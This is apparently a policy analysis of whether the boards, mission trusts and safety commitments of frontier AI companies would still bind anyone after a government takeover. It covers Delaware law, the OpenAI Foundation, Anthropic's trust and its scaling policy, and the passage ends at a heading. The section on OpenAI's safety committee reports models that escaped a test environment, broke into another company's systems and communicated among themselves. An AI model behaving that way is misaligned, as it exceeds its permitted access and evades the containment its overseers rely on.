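# What happens to the boards, charters and benefit trusts of frontier AI companies under a state takeover

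## Company boards, mission trusts and the forms of state takeover

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of them have given a body other than their investors the power to choose at least a majority of their directors: the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation at OpenAI, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) at Anthropic. Both companies wanted a counterweight to investors, who might press for profit at the expense of safety. A government, however, can take control without first owning a share. Here, "state takeover" means any step by which a government gains the power to direct a company's conduct, whether by order, by agreement or by taking the company. It is far from clear that these companies' boards, trusts and published promises would still bind anyone afterwards.

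Until 2026, state takeover of frontier AI companies was mostly a subject for scenario writers and closed policy discussions. That changed with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, a temporary government-directed restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a June executive order on government access to models before release, President Trump's interest in public stakes in the leading developers, and a draft Senate bill that mentions "potential nationalization". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, which surveys these events, concludes that the United States is not close to formal nationalization. It describes the contest as one over authority over models, especially who decides when a model is safe enough to release.

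### What boards, stockholders and certificates decide

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, so most of the terms used here come from Delaware law. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places a corporation's "business and affairs" under the management or direction of its board of directors. The board chooses the chief executive and oversees the rest of the business.

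Stockholders own the shares but have no right to manage the business from day to day, according to the textbook on Open Casebook. They elect directors and can remove them. They also vote on a few fundamental steps. The textbook chapter *Functions And Powers Of Directors* gives amendments to the certificate of incorporation as an example. The Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter also requires a stockholder vote to sell all or substantially all of the company's assets.

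The certificate of incorporation is the legal document that creates the corporation, states its purpose and sets out its classes of shares. Lawyers often call it a "charter", but the OpenAI Charter is a public statement of principles from 2018 with no standing in corporate law. Most of what is unusual about the AI companies depends on a rule that lets a certificate give one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A single share with no claim on profits can therefore control seats on a board, however many ordinary shares other people buy. The Delaware Code also lets a certificate give the board's powers to someone other than the directors. Both provisions apply regardless of who the shareholder or other person is, so a government that held the right share could use the same clause that a mission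 trust uses now.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose certificate of incorporation names a public benefit to promote. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic's named benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

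In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustee violates the trust's terms. In a purpose trust, the trustee holds property to achieve a stated aim, so there are no such beneficiaries to go to court. Delaware's purpose trust statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, makes these trusts valid even if their aim is not charitable, and provides for an "enforcer" who holds the trustees to the trust's terms.

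### Which developers have a mission body

Of the large American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a mission body above the board, meaning a body that picks directors to serve a purpose. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, which is a PBC. The LTBT elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors through a special class of stock, Class T. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compared this voting arrangement with founder control elsewhere in the industry.

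Founders control Google, Meta and xAI, and none of these companies has a mission body. According to the *2026 Proxy Statement* of Alphabet, Google's parent, holders of its Class A and Class B shares elect the directors. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over half of the votes. Meta's risk disclosures, quoted by the investor coalition ICCR (2026), refer to its founder's control of a majority of the voting power. A shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, puts Mark Zuckerberg's share of the voting power above 61%.

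xAI has changed its name and its owner. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates its acquisition of xAI to 2 February 2026. In July the business became SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported, and in October Elon Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Its corporate home may move again: later that month Rao and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*, reported talks on combining the two companies. What matters for a takeover is simpler. The SpaceX prospectus, filed in June, put Musk's voting power after the company's share offering at about 82.4%, enough to elect the whole board.

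These differences would matter to a government seeking consent. At SpaceX, one man's votes would be enough to pass almost any resolution. At Anthropic, a deal that needed both board and stockholder approval would have to satisfy both the founders and a board mostly chosen by the trust.

Corporate lawyers give less attention to public benefit corporation (PBC) status than to the power to choose directors. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) helps explain why. It argues that benefit corporations rely on statements of purpose, fiduciary duties and disclosure, none of which would do much to stop a board that used the public interest as a pretext. A body that appoints directors has power over who makes the decisions. The paper is concerned with the profit motive, but its reasoning also applies to a state. A statement of purpose gives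 nobody the means to refuse an agency's request, whereas a trust that can replace directors can at least choose people willing to refuse.

Legal power of that kind can still fail in practice. In November 2023 the OpenAI nonprofit's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him departed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, concludes from the episode that OpenAI and Anthropic had protected themselves against shareholders but not against others they depended on, such as staff with equity and large technology companies supplying computing power. A government can have similar leverage, because frontier developers want its contracts, its permits and its help with chips and electricity. It may therefore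 get its way at a company whose board remains legally independent.

### Three forms of state takeover

The simplest way to sort takeovers is by what happens to the board.

Under a compulsion order, a company keeps its directors and owners, but the directors must either carry out the order or contest it in court. A mild example is the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, without changing their boards or ownership.

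A control agreement is made with the consent of the board, and sometimes of the stockholders too. It may be a contract, a security agreement with an agency, or an issue of shares. It can include a golden share, which gives its holder, usually a government, a veto over listed decisions regardless of the size of its economic stake. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggested a milder arrangement for AI companies, in which the government appoints one or a few directors, and advised against a government majority. Proposed federal stakes in AI companies also count as control agreements if the companies agree to them.

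A taking or a conservatorship displaces the board. In a taking, the government acquires the company, its shares or its assets without consent, and the US Constitution requires just compensation. If the government takes the shares, the corporation continues with a new stockholder that can elect new directors. If it takes the models and data centers, the old directors may keep their seats, but their company then holds a large sum of money instead of the AI. In a conservatorship, a statute lets an agency assume the powers of both directors and stockholders, as happened to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. A mission body that acts by voting a share cannot use that vote during a conservatorship.

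Real takeovers are likely to mix these forms. A board may sign an agreement because it expects an order if it refuses, and corporate law will usually still treat the signature as the board's own act. The Cairo Review predicts that government control will escalate in stages, starting with reporting and testing, then a say over particular deployments, then classified development and priority access to capacity. The government would nationalize companies outright only in a crisis or if milder measures failed. The early stages need not amount to a takeover. The June 2026 executive order, for example, set up a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access to models before release, but it gave officials no power to direct the companies.

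### What it means to bind someone

Whether a safeguard binds depends on who owes the duty, to whom they owe it, who has standing to enforce it, and what a court could order. Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim, and duties that look strong as written often fail for lack of it.

Directors of a PBC owe their balancing duty to the corporation and its stockholders, not to the public. Under the Delaware Code, a person's interest in the named benefit does not create a duty to that person. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. For a listed company worth $1 trillion, the threshold is therefore $2 million rather than $20 billion. A court that reached the merits would defer heavily to the directors, who satisfy the duty if their decision is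 informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Trustees of a purpose trust have a duty to carry out its purpose. The trust's enforcer can sue them, and the trust's terms may reserve that right to the enforcer alone. If there is no enforcer, Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint one, but a person petitioning for the appointment needs more than "a general public interest" in the trust's aim. So a citizen who fears unsafe AI has no obvious way to sue either the directors or the trustees.

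The directors of a nonprofit owe their duties to its charitable purposes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that typically only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. After a federal takeover, the attorney general would still have standing as an official of a different government, though perhaps little desire to sue. A purpose trust may have no such outside official with standing.

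Once a government is involved, the hardest of the four questions is what a court could order. A Delaware judge might stop directors from voluntarily signing away control if they had a conflict of interest or failed to inform themselves, but would almost certainly not order them to defy a valid federal command, because valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. This conclusion rests on general principle, as no court has decided the point for an AI company. The company can still challenge the command's validity in court. A mission body may have more influence over that challenge than its enforceable duties suggest, because it helps choose the directors who decide whether to sue.

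None of these duties falls on the government, which did not sign the certificate or the trust agreement. A government that acquired a majority of the votes would hold its shares subject to the certificate, like any other stockholder. It could then elect sympathetic directors and amend the certificate, unless another class of stock could block the amendment.

### Entity, control and commitment survival

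A structure could "survive" a takeover in three senses: it still exists (entity survival), it still directs the company (control survival), or its promises still govern how the AI is used (commitment survival).

Suppose a trust elects four of the seven directors of a hypothetical company, Harrow AI, which has promised never to let its model select targets for weapons without a human decision. A federal order then requires Harrow to supply the model for automated targeting. Harrow can no longer keep its promise, even though its governance structure hasn't changed. The trust still exists, and its four directors still run everything the order doesn't cover.

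Suppose instead that the government takes all of Harrow's shares, including the trust's, and pays for them. The trust remains a legal person with trustees and a bank account, and it may spend the money only on its stated purpose. But it no longer elects any directors, and the government's new directors withdraw the promise at their first meeting.

In a last version, Congress puts Harrow into conservatorship, cancels the trust's share and winds up the trust. The agency in charge happens to share Harrow's view of automated weapons and copies the old rule into its own operating instructions. The trust's control of Harrow necessarily ends with the trust, but the commitment survives. However, the rule lasts only as long as the agency wants it, and neither Harrow's former trustees nor its former stockholders could go to court to keep it.

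## Public benefit duties and published safety commitments

Anthropic and OpenAI have made promises about safety in certificates of incorporation, contracts, published policies and statements of principle. The certificate contains the only one of these promises that Delaware law requires every public benefit corporation (PBC) to make. Delaware added the PBC to its corporation law in August 2013 (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, 2020).

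### The duty to balance

Under the Delaware Code, the benefit that a public benefit corporation (PBC) names in its certificate of incorporation can be a positive effect on people other than the stockholders, or a reduction of negative effects on them. Directors must balance this benefit with the interests of the stockholders and of the people the company affects, but the Code does not rank the benefit above or below those interests. A board can therefore claim to have balanced all three whether it sells its models to an army or refuses to.

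Directors also face little personal risk, even apart from courts' deference to their informed and disinterested decisions. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Without a conflict, a director's failure to balance the required interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for purposes of liability unless the certificate provides otherwise. Delaware lets a certificate excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. Most certificates have such a clause, and under it a director who carelessly neglected the public benefit would owe no damages.

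Open Casebook notes that stockholders of an ordinary corporation need no minimum stake to bring a derivative suit, a claim on the corporation's behalf. A suit to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty does require a minimum stake, but at Anthropic it is small. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, the $2 million threshold for listed companies is about 24,100 shares, whereas 2% of the company would be hundreds of millions of shares. Plaintiffs can pool their holdings, and many pension funds could meet the threshold alone.

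The threshold applies on the day the suit begins, so a takeover could change who qualifies. If news of government control halved the share price, plaintiffs would need about 48,200 shares. If the company left the stock exchange, the $2 million option would disappear and only holders of at least 2% could sue. If the government took every share, no private plaintiff would qualify.

A pension fund with enough Anthropic stock could sue over a control agreement between the company's board and the Pentagon. No court has decided a case like this, but the text of the Code suggests that the fund would almost certainly lose if the directors had taken advice, discussed the agreement's effects and did not stand to gain personally. The fund would have a better case if the board had never considered the public benefit, or if a director had been negotiating for a government job at the time. Even then, the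 Code provides no special remedy. A court could declare that the board had breached its duty, or block the agreement until the directors had considered it properly, but the same directors could then approve it again. Any damages in a derivative suit would go to Anthropic, not to the fund.

The duty helps directors refuse a deal more than it helps outsiders stop one. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argued that Twitter's directors would have violated their duties by turning down Elon Musk's high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A PBC's board can consider more than the price. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's board could reject a generous government offer because of how the government meant to use the models. It could also accept a poor offer on the ground that national security serves humanity.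 There is little experience with such decisions, since the listed PBCs before Anthropic, such as Warby Parker and Lemonade, are far smaller and sell things like glasses and insurance.

The Code also requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its benefit. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish such a report every year. The report includes a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and assesses progress under five headings, one of which is that AI strengthens democracy and global stability. But under the Code, the board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring them, so new directors could choose different ones.

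### Giving up PBC status

The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required holders of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock to approve before an ordinary corporation could become a PBC or a PBC could give up that status. The legislature repealed both requirements in 2020. The section that replaced them only prevents a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC.

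A public benefit corporation (PBC) can now delete its public benefit under the ordinary rules, which require the board to propose an amendment and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock to approve it. A merger into a company that is not a PBC normally needs the same two approvals. A company's certificate of incorporation can set stricter requirements. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% would supply an ordinary majority, but changes to the company's structure need substantial agreement from several parties, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*. Without such protections, a government that bought a majority of the votes could delete the benefit almost at once.

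xAI gave up its status with little fuss. Musk incorporated the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required an annual outside assessment and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI ended the status in May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The press noticed only the following year. xAI had no mission body that might have objected.

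### Where a company can put a promise

Harrow AI, the hypothetical company with a rule against automated targeting, could write that rule into any of four kinds of document. Who could enforce the rule would depend on which document contained it, even if the wording were identical.

If Harrow puts the rule in its certificate as a limit on what the corporation may do, any stockholder can ask a Delaware court to stop a breach. The $2 million threshold would not apply, because it covers only suits over the balancing duty. A judge could also tell fairly easily whether Harrow had broken the rule, which would be much harder with a purpose as broad as Anthropic's.

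If Harrow puts the rule in a contract, the parties can enforce it. For example, if a customer violates a contractual restriction on how it may use the model, Harrow can sue the customer or cut off the service. Employees and members of the public normally cannot sue, because they are not parties.

A published policy is not a contract with another party, so Harrow's board could revise its policy at any time, and outsiders could enforce it only if a statute gave them the right.

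A statement of principle is weaker still, because it usually lacks the detail that a court or even a conscientious employee would need to apply it. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock-market listing, but ABC News noted that the words were not legally binding.

### The OpenAI Charter's promise to step aside

In its Charter, OpenAI considered what it would do if another developer were about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" that developer's project, provided the project was "value-aligned" and careful about safety. By AGI, the company meant highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It was worried about a race to AGI that left no time for safety precautions. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger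 might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

A rival that sued to enforce OpenAI's promise to step aside and help a value-aligned project would probably have lost. The rival had given OpenAI nothing in return, and OpenAI had never settled how much help it would owe or who would decide whether a project was value-aligned. The promise therefore depended entirely on OpenAI's willingness to keep it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* nevertheless listed it beside the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

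In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise (Euronews 2026), although the 2018 text was still on its website in June. Earlier in April Sam Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that drives people to do crazy things, and that the remedy was to share the technology broadly so that nobody held the ring. His argument is a reason to be wary of helping any single project win. But OpenAI needed no outsider's consent to make this change, and anyone who had relied on the older promise had no obvious way to contest it. Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised its mission statement six times in nine years and removed the word "safely" when it restructured.

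### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is much more specific than the OpenAI Charter. It sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to develop or release a model. The first version, in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

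Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry-wide recommendations. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

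A narrower commitment to delay still applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay to match its competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk.

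The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some decided that such promises from any AI company were worthless. Anthropic would reply that it had always intended the Responsible Scaling Policy to be a living document. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can object, but its consent is not required. The critics still have a point, because a promise to pause matters most when competitors are racing ahead, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for withdrawing that promise.

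Anthropic's online version history (2026) lists three more versions by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause even where the RSP does not require it. Version 3.2 gave the LTBT the power to request outside review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had halted the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause applied to releasing models, not developing them, and came nine months after the company gave up its general commitment to hold back its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and hoped to formalize them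 over time. The decision to pause depended on the people in charge, and a government that replaced them could reverse it.

A government might not even need to amend the RSP. Anthropic can redact its public Risk Reports to comply with national security restrictions, and it can withhold material from outside reviewers where the law forbids disclosure. It could therefore leave details of a classified military program out of the reports without breaching the policy. The RSP also covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic addresses other concerns in a separate Usage Policy, so a new controller could comply fully with the RSP and still use the models in ways Anthropic now forbids.

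### Who can enforce a published commitment

California has given some published commitments legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code (2026), a developer that does not follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to failing to report serious incidents and to making certain false or misleading statements.

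Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million during the bill's passage and added an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it writes for itself, but the developer can weaken that framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

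SB 53 may not cover the RSP, because Anthropic states in a footnote that it addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. Breaching the RSP would therefore not automatically breach the frameworks that California enforces. A materially false statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk could still violate the law, wherever the company made it.

Consumer-protection law covers a wider range of statements, but only if they mislead people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, but private citizens cannot sue under the federal statute it enforces. California's Unfair Competition Law allows suits by public prosecutors and by private plaintiffs who have lost money or property because of the practice. A company that kept advertising a safeguard after secretly dropping it would be an obvious target. An openly announced change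 like version 3.0 would be much harder to challenge, because withdrawing a promise that was sincere when made does not turn it into a deception.

A government is therefore the most likely enforcer of a published commitment. After a federal takeover, the FTC would have little reason to object, because it would belong to the same government that had told the company to depart from the commitment. California's attorney general would be more independent, but could not punish a company for obeying a valid federal order. The attorney general might still insist that the company publish its revised framework, unless federal secrecy rules prevented that, and could sue if the company claimed to follow rules it had abandoned.

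### What a new controller would inherit

If a government bought a controlling share of a PBC, the company's certificate would stay in force. The government's directors would have to balance the same three interests as their predecessors, but they could treat national security as a benefit to humanity and might see no need to amend the certificate. Any remaining private stockholders with enough stock could sue, but they would probably lose. A specific prohibition like Harrow's would be a greater obstacle, because the government would have to amend the certificate before its directors could lawfully approve the forbidden use.

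The company's contracts would generally stay in force, since the corporation, not its owners, is the party to them. Customers and suppliers could still enforce what it owed them. But the company holds the right to enforce its usage restrictions, so its new controller could waive them. If the customer were an agency of the same government, the government would in effect be on both sides of the contract. A government that took only the models and data centers would leave the contracts with the old company.

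A state that took over these companies could also rewrite their published safety policies. Anthropic's new directors would have to consult the LTBT, if it still existed, and publish the revised RSP with a record of the changes, unless they also removed those requirements. Under OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP, the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker. Whoever chose the chief executive would therefore have great influence over releases, although OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general lets a safety committee of the nonprofit halt them.

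The OpenAI Charter would impose no legal duty on a new controller, but it might be useful to one. A government with its own AGI program could call that program value-aligned and safety-conscious, then cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with such a project and start helping it.

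## The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. In December 2024 it proposed a split: the for-profit company would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. When OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept the power to choose the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC.

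### The Foundation's shares

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the other 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A tax filing valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its percentage stake has probably fallen since. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that a $122 billion fundraising round in March 2026 would have cut it to 22.3% if all the money bought new shares.

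The Foundation controls OpenAI through a separate class of shares, Class N common stock, whatever percentage of the company it owns. Only the holder of Class N stock can appoint OpenAI's directors, however many other shares a government buys.

The Foundation's power to remove directors is less exclusive than its power to appoint them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points to a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote together to remove a director the Foundation supported. If the Foundation held 22.3%, they would need about 86%. A government that bought enough stock could remove three of the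 company's nine directors each year, but the Foundation would choose their successors.

The restructuring made it harder to remove the chief executive. The October 2025 bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. This comparison comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and appears in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Sam Altman is the only employee on the board, so six of the other eight directors would have to vote to remove him. The Foundation, or a government that had acquired the Class N stock, could first replace directors who were reluctant to do so.

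OpenAI also plans to list its shares. It filed confidential paperwork with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2026, AP (2026) reported, and its finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's power to appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the power will survive any rearrangement of the share classes.

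### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's other main power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, a group of Foundation directors who oversee how the company develops and deploys models. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

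Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow a product launch, but resisting a government demand would be harder.

It is less clear how much the committee knows. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed some of the models communicating with each other as early as May. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs, and no evidence that the committee had its own staff. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

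A more basic uncertainty in a takeover is what counts as a release. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The committee could plausibly treat delivering a model to a classified military network as a deployment that needed its approval, and the company could answer that it was only supplying a customer. It is not publicly known whether the committee reviewed the contract OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in February 2026.

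### What OpenAI promised the states

OpenAI's promises to California are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement between the attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the nonprofit. These are the ones that matter most for control:

| Promise | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | While the Foundation holds the Class N stock |
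| The company obtains the Foundation's written approval before changing its mission or governance guidelines, selling material assets, issuing more Class N stock, creating most other stock that can vote on directors, or amending its certificate in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm | While the Foundation holds the Class N stock |
| The company's directors consider only the mission, and not profit, on safety and security issues | Until both parties end the memorandum |
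| The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and the Foundation tells the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority | Until both parties end the memorandum |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in Class N rights, or the move of either headquarters out of California | Until both parties end the memorandum |

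The first two promises last only as long as the Foundation wants them to, because the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. California is entitled to notice of such a decision but can't veto it. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. It sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the attorney general could ask a judge to order the Foundation to comply. Bonta also reserved all his other rights, including his powers under charity law.

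In the memorandum, the Foundation promised California what the company would do. The company is not a party to the memorandum, but the Foundation can keep those promises because it controls the company. If a government took the company from the Foundation, California could still hold the Foundation to the memorandum but would struggle to enforce it against the new owner.

The approval rights also protect the company's structure better than they protect the use of its models. The Foundation would have to approve a sale of the models to a government, but not necessarily a contract that gave an agency a say over how the company deployed them. A golden share that carried vetoes but no vote on directors would need the Foundation's approval only if it harmed the Class N stock in particular or fell under another item on the list. The same might be true of the 5% federal stake OpenAI has proposed.

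Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, achieved a similar result by making her statement of no objection to the restructuring conditional on a set of commitments from OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes these commitments, which include the appointment power, the committee's power to halt releases and advance notice of significant changes in governance. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents paragraph by paragraph and found the 21-day notice period in both.

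Both states also made the OpenAI Charter part of the deal. The company must publish it as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and if it took the Charter down, either attorney general could complain that it had broken its commitment. This gives the Charter's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival a little more legal support than an ordinary statement of principle, though the promise is still not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

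### Nine directors on both boards

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way to avoid "fragmented governance". In July 2026 it added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with a possible listing in 2027. The Foundation then had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

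In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed an eleventh director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who also joined the safety committee. He is one of two Foundation directors without a seat on the company's board, which he attends only as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% within three years and wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He is also a federal employee at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, and would be in an awkward position if the department wanted control of OpenAI.

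Christiano's appointment may not satisfy both states. Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including the committee's chair. Kolter and Christiano meet that requirement. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025 and has since left the company's board. OpenAI could reply that Christiano was a current director when the year ended. This disagreement would be minor, but similar differences in wording could matter a lot in a larger dispute.

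Critics think the overlap makes the Foundation's control nominal. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, out of the ten in office before Christiano joined. Vélez and Vince run banks that are OpenAI customers, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Taylor testified in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. Directors who see their role this way are unlikely to dismiss themselves from the company's board for neglecting the mission.

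The final agreements are much stronger than the plan OpenAI first proposed in December 2024. Under that plan, the nonprofit's only say over the company would have been its votes as a minority stockholder, and the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their influence over the company. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan, but said the restructuring was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The nonprofit lost the power it had before 2025 to manage the whole business, as well as the right it had reserved to govern AGI.

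Kolter's testimony partly answers Weissman, since a committee that has delayed two models has imposed something on the company. But the critics' point is stronger in a takeover than in ordinary business. The Foundation can protect the company from a government only if its directors refuse what the company's directors have accepted, and nine of the eleven sit on both boards. The reply to the critics is also stronger in a takeover, because the original plan did not require anyone to notify a state official before a transfer of control.

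### Why attorneys general enforce a charity's purpose

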